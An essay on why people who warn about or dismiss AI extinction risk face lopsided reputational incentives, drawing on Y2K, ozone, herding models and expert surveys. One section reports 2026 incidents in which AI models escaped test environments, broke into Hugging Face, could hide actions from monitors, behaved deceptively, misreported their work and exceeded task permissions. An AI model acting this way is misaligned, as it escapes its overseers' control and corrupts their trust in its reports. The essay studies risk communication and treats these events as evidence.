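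But a penalty encourages care only if taking care helps to avoid it. Suppose a columnist could reach a more accurate estimate of AI risk by studying for a month, and that publishing it would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The US government valued a life at $7 million when it assessed health regulations, according to Wiener's 2005 review. At that rate, the reduction in risk is worth 0.7 cents to the columnist and $56 million to all eight billion people alive.

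The columnist has almost no selfish reason to check whether he is right, though he has every reason to hope so. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, makes a similar point about voters, who gain very little personally from learning about existential risk because one person has so little influence over it.

With most dangers, an accurate belief protects the person who holds it. Someone who believes a hurricane warning can drive inland, while a neighbour who doubts it may drown. But a columnist who correctly expects human extinction will die with everyone else, even if the belief leads him to spend his pension early.

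An ordinary speaker with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing extinction has a warning threshold of about 24%, because she values her survival so much. If her chance is one in a billion, the threshold goes back to 57%.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this kind of explanation is partly true but overdone. They give more weight to wishful thinking and to people getting used to terrible risks. The rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded, and Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. Both men could have protected themselves by being more careful, so they had a strong personal reason to judge the danger correctly. These cases are hand-picked and not typical of engineers, but they show that fear of death doesn't guarantee good judgement.

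### People whose judgement does change the outcome

The head of an AI laboratory has a good selfish reason to read safety reports carefully, because his judgement can affect his own chance of survival. Suppose he can lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point by delaying a product. At $7 million per life, his own share of the benefit is $70,000, and a rich man would probably pay far more than that to avoid a 1% chance of death.

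He may still not have a strong enough selfish reason to delay. The benefit to everyone alive is $560 trillion, eight billion times his share, and the product might bring him money and fame worth much more to him than that share. Caring about his own life should make him want an accurate estimate, but it won't make him as cautious as the rest of us would like.

He may also believe that his influence is small, because a rival will build the same system if he doesn't. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that Elon Musk, after years of warnings, explained in June 2025 that he had joined the AI race because "it's happening whether I do it or not". Each company could be right that it makes little difference alone, even though the companies together determine the outcome.

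The heads of laboratories have not always given low estimates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Perhaps people with influence are more honest about the danger because it threatens their own lives too. But DeepMind went on building AI, so his estimate is weak evidence that self-preservation makes anyone careful.

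The objection also holds only if the person regards extinction as a loss. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI system through rewards), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all and humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

Ministers can change the outcome through regulation, but their careers depend on other things. Leigh says that even the most altruistic policymakers are under strong pressure to deal with immediate, local and visible problems. If the risk of extinction is 10% over a century, spread evenly, the chance that it happens in a particular three-year term is about 0.3%, whereas voters will almost certainly complain about prices during that term.

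A thousand dismissive columns might together stop a safety law, yet each columnist could truthfully say that his own column made no difference.

### Disasters that leave survivors

The survivors of a disaster can hold people accountable for it only if they still have working institutions. If AI permanently disempowered humanity, people might remember who had told them not to worry but have no court, newspaper or employer that could do anything about it.

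Some of the best-known estimates don't show how the risk divides between extinction and disasters with survivors. Leigh cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, with AI accounting for about ten percentage points. He also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave a probability above 10% to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The questions didn't separate those two outcomes, and they left out disasters from which humanity would recover, where blame is most likely. The baseline shares used to calculate the warning threshold are therefore still assumptions.

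Extinction could be much less likely than a smaller catastrophe and still account for most of the expected harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and a 10% chance that it kills ten million people. Survivors could then assign blame in ten out of eleven catastrophes. But extinction accounts for 80 million expected deaths, and the smaller disaster for only one million. People who dismiss AI risk would therefore have to fear for their reputations only in the smaller disaster, which accounts for about 1% of the expected deaths.

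Fear of blame for a smaller disaster might still make people more careful about extinction, if the same mistake could cause both. Weil accepts a similar limit on lawsuits, since expected liability can deter large incidents only if they are correlated with smaller, more likely ones.

This gives dismissers a reason to limit their claims to extinction. A serious cyberattack could embarrass a commentator who says AI is harmless, but only extinction could refute one who says just that AI won't kill everybody. Marcus's advice not to worry about extinction by 2030 is protected in this way, whatever his reasons for giving it.

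## Why does a prevented disaster earn no credit?

When a precaution prevents a disaster, people see what they spent on it but not what it prevented. In *The Black Swan* (2007), the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb imagines a legislator who makes airlines fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors, under a law that takes effect on 10 September 2001, so the attacks of 11 September never happen. Nobody puts up a statue to the legislator, the airlines resent the expense, and he may well lose his seat. The voters in the story never find out what the doors prevented, although Taleb's readers know.

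### What can an observer learn from a quiet period?

Suppose some danger has a 20% chance of being real. If it is real, it has a 50% chance of becoming apparent during a given period, or 5% if people take precautions.

In 1,000 worlds like this, all with precautions, the danger is real in 200 and shows itself in 10. Of the 990 quiet worlds, 190 have a real danger, so after a quiet period the probability that the danger was real is 190/990, or 19%. Without precautions, the danger would show itself in 100 worlds, and 100 of the 900 quiet ones, or 11%, would have a real danger.

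So an observer who remembers the precautions should lower her estimate from 20% to 19%. An observer who forgets them will lower it to 11%, which marks the warner down too far. If the chances stay the same in every period, the mistake grows:

| Quiet periods in a row | Probability that the danger is real, with precautions | Same, without precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 11% |
| 5 | 16% | 0.8% |
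| 10 | 13% | 0.02% |

After ten quiet periods, the forgetful observer is almost certain that the warner imagined the whole thing, when the right answer is still 13%.

If no disaster occurs, neither observer's estimate of the probability that the danger was real rises above 20%. Even perfect precautions would only leave the estimate where it started, because no disaster would occur whether or not the danger was real. Precautions also cut the warner's chance of being visibly proved right from 10% to 1%.

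A careful observer therefore gives the warner no credit for an averted disaster, but hardly any blame either. Her reputation suffers much only if her audience forgets the precautions or resents paying for them. The warning threshold calculated earlier includes the full false-alarm penalty when a disaster is averted, which is too harsh if her audience is careful.

Even the careful observer can't say that the precautions achieved anything, because they stopped a disaster in only 90 of the 990 quiet worlds, or about 9%, and the rest would have been quiet anyway. They were still worth taking if the disaster would have cost more than about eleven times as much as they did. But to see this, an observer has to judge the decision on the evidence available at the time, which is more work than looking at what happened.

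### Do voters reward preparedness?

Natural disasters are a good test of whether prevention earns credit, because floods and storms recur often enough for researchers to measure what preparation saves. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) covers about 3,100 US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compares the vote for the president's party in each county with federal disaster spending there over the previous three years. Some of the money went to relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and the rest went to preparedness, such as flood control and hurricane planning.

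Counties differ in many ways that affect both votes and spending, so the regressions include county and year fixed effects, which remove the influence of anything permanent about a county and anything that affected the whole country in a particular election. Healy and Malhotra also controlled for disaster damage and for the party's previous vote share. They could then test whether the president's party did better in a county when that county got more money than usual.

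Relief spending won the incumbent party votes, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. On the same logarithmic scale, the coefficient was 0.454 for relief and −0.136 for preparedness, and only the relief coefficient was statistically distinguishable from zero.

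Voting this way is expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 over all future years. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average, and they acknowledge that the next project would probably return less, since governments tend to do the most urgent work first.

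It is less clear that the inference problem explains the result. Healy and Malhotra list it as a possible mechanism, because voters can't observe what the damage would have been without the spending. But when they divided relief by recipient, only money paid directly to individuals won votes. Relief that helped a whole community, such as grants for clearing debris, won none, although its results were visible. Perhaps voters simply reward direct payments. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether direct payments for preparedness would also win votes. The study also measures credit for presidents who spent money on precautions, which may differ from credit for the people who advised them to.

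Voters do become interested in prevention after a disaster. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California voters approved a $4.1 billion bond measure for flood control. Late that year, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood and hurricane protection their top concern.

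One federal programme may have made prevention popular without a disaster. Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and leaders. The change in the Democrats' vote share between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9% higher in the counties that took part, though Healy and Malhotra warn that something else about those counties could be responsible. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, the day an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area, where Project Impact got some of the credit for limiting the damage.

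### The Year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent heavily to find and fix this fault, known as Y2K or the millennium bug. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, puts the cost at an estimated A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong when the date changed. The worst failure reported from Australia or New Zealand in the first hour was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

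By 6 January 2000, some people were already saying that computer consultants had made up the Y2K bug, according to *Rankin On Thursday* (Rankin, 2000), a newspaper-style column that defended the spending. In *The last word on Y2K* (2000), the economist W. Brian Arthur tells a parable about a German town that hires rat preventers at great expense just before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the city fathers summon the preventers to explain why so much had been spent on rats that weren't there.

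Unlike Arthur's town, the Y2K case had a comparison group. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head thought that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe mostly ignored the problem. The US and Australian governments issued travel warnings and took steps towards withdrawing non-essential embassy staff from countries they considered unready. Quiggin reports that those countries were fine, and so were the small businesses and schools in the English-speaking world that hadn't prepared.

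The absence of trouble is much stronger evidence against a danger in an unprotected place than in a protected one. Suppose the danger in the worked example, if real, would have given each of ten unprepared countries an independent 50% chance of trouble. If none of them had trouble, the probability that the danger was real would fall from 20% to 0.02%, the same as after ten trouble-free periods without precautions.

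Real countries are less independent than that. America's official Y2K council suggested that the unprepared countries were less technically advanced and so less exposed. Quiggin calls this explanation absurd for Italy, and points out that countries with older computers should have had more trouble. Others suggested that the unprepared countries had borrowed solutions from the United States. Quiggin replies that if borrowing worked so well, Australia should have done the same.

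Some of the danger was certainly real. Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in *Y2K*, and programmers replied to defend their work. One had written software for medical laboratories, and said his team had found faults that would have affected a company providing pathology services to millions of patients in Queensland. Quiggin agrees that critical systems needed fixing in advance, but he thinks other systems, down to microwave ovens, should have been repaired only after they failed. So Y2K was probably an averted disaster in some systems and a false alarm in many others. Nobody worked out the proportions, and Australia's official report, which was 17 pages long, did not try to compare costs with benefits.

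Quiggin's account of why officials overspent counts against the argument that speakers suffer more for raising alarm than for dismissing a risk. A manager who proposed to wait and repair failures would have gained only a little by saving money. If something had then broken, he would have taken the blame, and his employer might have faced a lawsuit. American juries have little sympathy for organisations that ignore a known risk, even an unlikely one. A manager who ordered a full programme of checks had almost nothing to fear, since he could attribute a quiet New Year to his good work, and no litigation over wasted money followed.

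Uncertainty about whether precautions prevented a disaster denies credit to people whose warnings were justified, but it also protects people whose warnings were not. In the payoff table, L was close to zero for these officials and D was large, so it made sense for them to demand precautions even if they privately expected no trouble. Quiggin was among the sceptics who had predicted a non-event in 1999, and he says they got "vindication, but no credit". He is not a neutral judge of how much credit he deserved, but the comparison with Italy supports his claim.

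Y2K had some features that AI lacks. The deadline was known to the minute, and any failure would have happened to a particular organisation, whose customers would have survived and could have sued it. An official who called for checks was also agreeing with nearly every other official in the English-speaking world, so if he was wrong, nearly all his peers had made the same mistake.

### How the ozone warners got their credit

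In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, threatened the ozone layer. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules, because it takes an oxygen atom from one molecule, loses it in a second reaction, and can then react with another.

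Chemists could test these reactions in a laboratory without waiting for a catastrophe. In 1985, British scientists reported some of the damage, a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1987, research aircraft found high levels of chlorine monoxide, a product of the first reaction, where the ozone was disappearing. That year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs. In 1995, Molina and Rowland shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had earlier shown how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone.

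The Nobel committee could judge the ozone researchers by a mechanism that other scientists had measured and a hole visible on satellite maps, rather than by the absence of a disaster. Because the mechanism is so well understood, researchers can also estimate the damage that controls on CFCs prevented, whereas nobody has a comparable estimate for Y2K. A NASA-led team calculated in 2009 that without those controls, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065.

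The ozone case is only a partial exception to the claim that prevention earns no credit. The precaution came too late to prevent the hole, and without the hole the scientists who gave the warning might have waited longer than 21 years for their prize. The prize was also for their chemistry, so someone who had given the same warning in 1974 on a hunch would have been just as right but would have received nothing.

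### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

In 2026, OpenAI twice paused training because of what its own systems had done, and then cancelled a release. In July, two of its models escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI cited this incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its safety rules. Heath (2026) reported that day, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety.

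In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet.

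These pauses left better evidence than a quiet period normally does. One break-in had already happened, and the tests then found working escape routes, which OpenAI says it closed. This is closer to ozone than to Y2K because outsiders can learn how the harm would have come about, though they can't tell how much harm the pauses prevented. They also have to trust OpenAI about the repairs. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

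Less is known about the danger from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but said on 28 September that it would not. In internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the press reports did not identify.

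These test findings don't show how the model would have affected its users. It might have caused another incident like the one involving Hugging Face, or it might only have annoyed people by claiming to have finished work it hadn't.

The press did not treat the cancellation as a false alarm. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons, and relayed the Wall Street Journal's view that misbehaving agents could slow the whole industry. Both that article and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* presented the decision in the context of the summer's incidents, which probably did much to make it look reasonable. A company that cancelled a product over a danger nobody had seen might be received less favorably.

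The cancellation also did little harm, at least to customers, so nobody had much reason to blame the people who had asked for caution. OpenAI told reporters on the day of the cancellation that more models were coming soon, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost per task.

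The replacement isn't obviously safer. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. That resembles one of the faults that kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground on alignment, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. These tests compared GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, so they don't settle whether it behaves better than GPT-6.1.

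If GPT-6.2 Astra causes no serious trouble, people may decide that GPT-6.1 would have been harmless too. But OpenAI says it has applied its strongest safeguards yet to Astra, and those safeguards could be the reason for the lack of trouble.

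## Which estimate is the conventional one, and do people shade what they say?

Keynes's maxim favours whatever view the people around the speaker already hold, which isn't always the dismissive one. An Australian official who ordered needless Y2K checks failed conventionally, along with nearly all his peers, but an Italian official who ordered the same checks would have been almost alone in his mistake.

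### How a shared mistake protects a reputation

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show how reputational herding can lead a manager to copy another's investment decision and ignore good information of his own. Their model works as follows:

1. Two managers, A and B, each decide whether to make the same kind of investment. Each is either able or less able, and neither knows which.
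2. Each privately receives a good or bad signal about the investment. An able manager's signal is informative, and a less able manager's signal is noise.
3. A decides first. B sees A's decision and then makes his own.
4. Everyone learns whether the investment was profitable, and employers revise their opinion of each manager. The managers care only about that opinion.

The idea that a shared error attracts less blame also depends on the assumption that able managers tend to be right or wrong together. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, describes them as seeing "a piece of the same truth", while less able managers see unrelated noise. Agreement is therefore itself a sign of ability. If two managers disagree, at least one is probably less able, and employers can't be sure which.

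Suppose half of all managers are able, the investment has a 50% chance of paying off, and two able managers always get the same signal. A has declined to invest, but B's signal is good. The two signals cancel out, so B thinks the chance of success is still 50%. The table shows how likely employers will then think it is that B is able, if they assume he acted on his own signal.

| What happens to B | Able managers' signals are right 80% of the time | Able managers' signals are right 60% of the time |
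|---|---|---|
| He invests and is right alone | 53% | 40% |
| He invests and is wrong alone | 13% | 27% |
| He copies A and both are right | 65% | 62% |
| He copies A and both are wrong | 46% | 57% |

With 80% accuracy, B's reputation averages 33% if he follows his own signal and 56% if he copies A, so he copies. His reputation starts at 50% and falls by four points if he and A are both wrong, but by 37 if he alone is wrong.

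With 60% accuracy, B does better by being wrong with A than by being right alone, as Keynes said about reputation. In this example, Keynes's maxim holds whenever able managers are right less than 75% of the time. It should therefore apply best to subjects on which even the best judges are not very reliable, probably including long-run forecasts of AI risk.

Employers may eventually realise that B copies A whatever his own signal is. They then learn nothing from his agreement, and his reputation stays at 50%. Dissent is still risky for him if they take it as a sign that his signal differed from A's.

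The model also assumes that everybody soon learns how the investment turned out, which isn't true of a forecast about 2100. If employers in the example never learn the outcome, B's reputation is 60% when he agrees with A and 33% when he doesn't, no matter how accurate able managers are.

In a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that managers can herd even if able managers' errors are unrelated. In the example, B would then do equally well by copying A or following his own signal, but only if the investment has exactly an even chance of success. If its chance is slightly better than even and A invests, B will invest too, because investing is then more likely to be right. B is trying to look right in this case, and having company doesn't protect him if he is wrong.

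It is hard to say how well the assumption about shared errors fits AI. Able researchers read the same papers and test the same systems, so they may well make the same mistakes. But people who know little about AI may also agree, because they all read the same newspaper column. Agreement would then be poor evidence of ability, although an audience might still treat it as good evidence.

The model works the same way in both directions. If A had invested and B's signal had been bad, B would have invested too. Herding can therefore make a group too worried about AI or not worried enough, depending on what the first speaker said.

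### Different audiences have different safe answers

Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, shows how much opinion differs between professional groups. He asked respondents to rate their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated averaged 1.57 among AI safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. The statement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly averaged 1.29, 2.93 and 2.71 respectively.

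The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from just seven people. Most of those seven had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship. But if seven colleagues agree this strongly, another colleague who thinks the risk is overstated may hesitate to say so.

The academics' average is close to the middle of the scale, so they may have no single conventional answer. A low estimate might be safe in one department and embarrassing in another, and the same may be true of ministries.

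Suppose a researcher privately puts the risk at 10%. If she works among people who say 1%, she might say 3% in public. At the February 2026 summit on existential security, where the median estimate was 25%, she might say 20%. Keynes's maxim therefore predicts that people will shade their estimates, publicly giving a higher or lower number than the one they privately hold.

Herding alone doesn't support the argument that speakers are penalised more for alarm than for dismissal. For that argument to hold, low estimates must also be conventional among the people with the most power over a speaker's career, such as employers, funders and officials. That may have been true in the AI field in 2012, but it's harder to believe of a safety organisation whose funders worry about extinction.

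Safety researchers could also have high estimates even if none of them exaggerate, because people who are already worried are more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

### Price's reputation trap

A manager in the herding model suffers for being wrong alone, but on some subjects a scientist can suffer just for being curious. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, calls such a subject a reputation trap. Outsiders avoid it because anyone who takes it seriously loses standing. The people already working on it have such a bad name that others ignore their evidence, so they can't use that evidence to repair their reputation. Even a scientist who says the idea is probably wrong but worth checking risks losing standing.

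Price, a philosopher, helped found a research centre partly to deal with this problem. In spring 2012, while discussing plans for it with Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn and others, he remarked that some of the risks they wanted to study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said the project was important because serious risks might be getting too little attention as a result of that reputation.

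They decided that the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk could act as a "reputational counterweight". It would lend the good name of Cambridge and its distinguished supporters to neglected risks, to help find out which ones deserved attention. In 2017 the centre invited researchers who felt they had met with this kind of disapproval to speak at a workshop. Their fields included AI risk, nanotechnology risk and geoengineering.

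Another of the fields was cold fusion, Price's main example. In 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have found signs of nuclear fusion at around room temperature. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and most physicists dismissed it. Price thinks these physicists reason in a circle, because they ignore new positive results on the grounds that cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because the early attempts to reproduce it failed.

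Carl Gotzmer, the chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory, said people who had tried working on cold fusion considered it "a career ender". In 2019 it emerged that Google had been paying university researchers to look for it. They found no evidence of it, but Gotzmer said their paper prompted his group to take up the subject. The European Union also gave two projects about €9.7 million in total, and its description of one mentions Google's work. Google's reputation seems to have made the subject safer for other researchers.

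Price argues that even a 5% chance that cold fusion is real would justify serious attention, because the world badly needs clean energy and investigating it would take few resources. His critics accepted the principle but put the chance far below 5%, so they were happy to leave cold fusion in the reputation trap.

Price bet several of them, at long odds, that at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence within three years. In 2019, three physicists unanimously ruled that he had lost, but they were more open to his weaker claim that the subject deserved attention. Some of the 18 reviewers the US Department of Energy consulted in 2004 were also open to that claim, and a third of the 18 found the evidence for these reactions at least somewhat convincing.

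Most fringe ideas are wrong, as Price acknowledges, and the critics are right that scientists need some way to avoid spending their careers on them. Any crank can also blame a reputation trap for his lack of readers. A subject's bad reputation is reasonable evidence against it if people formed their opinion by checking the claims, but very weak evidence if they are only repeating what others have said.

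Price's argument also supports alarm about AI less than it first appears to. Cold fusion and AI risk are both cheap to study, but an alarmist estimate of AI risk also calls for costly precautions. A 5% chance that somebody is right may justify paying for research without justifying halting a whole industry. The argument is a reason to let people discuss a high estimate without losing their standing, but it isn't a reason to believe the estimate.

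### Signing a warning together

If many respected people give the same warning at the same time and it proves to be a false alarm, none of them is wrong alone. An organiser can collect the names privately and publish them all at once, so nobody has to go first like manager A.

The Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement of this kind in May 2023. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and went on to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to Field, many of the most notable people in AI signed it. In July 2026, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter gave signatories another chance to raise the alarm together.

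The 2023 sentence specifies no probability, date or particular precaution. Somebody who puts the risk at 1% could sign it alongside somebody who puts it at 50%, and ten years without a catastrophe wouldn't prove either of them wrong. Signing has a much smaller L in the payoff table than publishing a personal estimate of 20%, so the threshold for speaking is lower.

For the same reason, a signature is weak evidence of what the signatory believes. Signing can also become conventional. Once most of the famous researchers in a field have signed a warning, those who refuse may have to explain themselves, and some may sign even though they consider it overstated.

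### Waiting for a fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people were ignoring the danger of AI because they were afraid of looking foolish. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

He begins with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in questionnaires in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups failed to react or report the smoke, even when it made them cough.

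If three students each had a 75% chance of responding and ignored one another, at least one would respond about 98% of the time. Someone responded in only three of the eight real groups (38%). Eight groups is a small sample, but Yudkowsky had read about several replications and variations, and he thought the effect was very large.

He explains that nobody wants to be seen panicking over nothing. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees that they look calm too. A fire alarm solves this problem because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment. It works even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. Yudkowsky couldn't remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire.

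In 2017, some people thought it was too early to work on making AGI safe and that researchers should start when it was closer. Yudkowsky replied that no future development would serve as an alarm that made it socially safe for everyone to worry at once. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today.

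Grace (2021), who led the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, agrees with about half of the essay. She tentatively accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious, but she doesn't think fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person sitting among actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do.

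She also doubts that people need an alarm. Concern usually grows as evidence accumulates, people argue about it, and a few brave ones speak early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for the next person to speak. In *Beyond fire alarms*, she points out that climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons all led to a lot of caution, although there was no single moment when it became acceptable to worry about them.

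Events in 2026 fit Grace's account better. After OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, LeCun still said he was not worried at all. No single alarm settled the matter, but people were discussing extinction more openly than in 2017. Grace doesn't claim that this gradual process is fast enough. She thinks it is biased towards nonchalance and that people should try to correct for the bias.

Grace notes that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, in which people who see others looking relaxed fail to interpret the smoke as dangerous at all. Those who stayed in the room reportedly said they had thought it wasn't smoke. If they were sincere, the group had changed what they believed rather than made them hide their fear.

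### Do AI experts say what they believe?

Researchers could detect shading by asking the same people for an anonymous estimate and a public one. They could also split a sample at random, promise anonymity to half, and tell the other half that their answers will appear under their names. If the maxim is right, academics in a sceptical department should give lower estimates under their names than anonymously, and safety researchers should give higher ones.

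Field collected no personal information in his survey, so his respondents had little reason to protect their reputations. But he did not compare their answers with what they say in public, so the survey does not test whether they shade their public statements.

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Around two-thirds of the respondents were academics. Experts who already cared about AI safety may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages are weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

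The academics were divided over whether catastrophic risks were overstated, even when they answered anonymously. The survey therefore gives little sign that many of them are secretly terrified. The handful of safety researchers gave very worried answers anonymously, so their concern doesn't seem to be just for show.

Respondents could also hold views that would sound contradictory in public. Across the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that those risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. They could sound alarmist to one audience and dismissive to another while saying only what they believed.

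Field's own explanation for low concern is that many experts don't know the arguments. He asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who were more familiar with the term were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated.

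He found a larger difference for "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

If Field is right, many people who dismiss the risk in public are sincere. But the evidence for his explanation isn't strong. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with people's answers, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in them. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and are worried about the risk, so including them strengthens the correlation.

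Field also randomly gave each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story about AI, and asked about their beliefs before and after. The warnings had no statistically significant effect. This counts only weakly against the idea that experts would worry more if they knew the arguments, because each reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, about 22 for each reading.

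An anonymous survey gives people a chance to reveal beliefs they hide in public, but it can't detect social pressure that has changed what they believe. Researchers who have become less worried because their colleagues look calm, or more worried because their colleagues look frightened, will give the same answer with or without their names. Field's results are compatible with a lot of this kind of herding.

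### What an incentive tells the listener

Proof that someone gains by giving a particular estimate would not show that the estimate is wrong. A smoke detector salesman profits from fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. The incentive does change how much a listener can learn from the statement.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger from AI is serious. A safety researcher would warn her with 95% probability if the danger were serious and 80% probability if it weren't, because warnings are normal in his field. His warning should raise her estimate only to about 23%. If he would warn her in either case, she should stay at 20%, and not go lower just because he benefits from her fear.

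Suppose the warning comes from someone in a department where warnings are embarrassing. There is a 30% chance he would speak up if the danger were serious and a 3% chance if it weren't. His warning should raise her estimate to about 71%. If he dismisses the danger instead, as his colleagues expect, her estimate should fall only to about 15%.

The same reasoning makes a low estimate from a safety researcher more informative than one from a sceptical academic. But to adjust for this, a listener has to know which answer is conventional among the speaker's colleagues, and she may easily get that wrong. For example, it would take courage to voice Yudkowsky's warnings in some departments, but not in organisations where people already agree with him and such warnings are routine.

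## What have warners and dismissers of AI risk paid so far?

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction yet, but the people who argue about it have already gained or lost jobs, money and allies in government. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger backed him that evening and gave his estimate of more than 10%. Yann LeCun thought such talk was deluded, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, called the reaction a panic.

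| Measure | Warners | Dismissers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Coxon resigned; Hubinger kept his post | LeCun runs his own company; Sacks moved from one government post to another before the summer's incidents |
| Money | Coxon lost unvested shares; donors support groups that warn | LeCun's company raised about $1 billion before the incidents |
| Access to officials | New York's council invited Coxon to testify | Sacks advises the president |
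| Press | Enormous attention for Coxon, then some ridicule | Interviews for LeCun; less attention for academic critics |
| Political attack | The White House and the Defense Department attacked a movement linked to the warnings | Critics accused Sacks of conspiracy-mongering |

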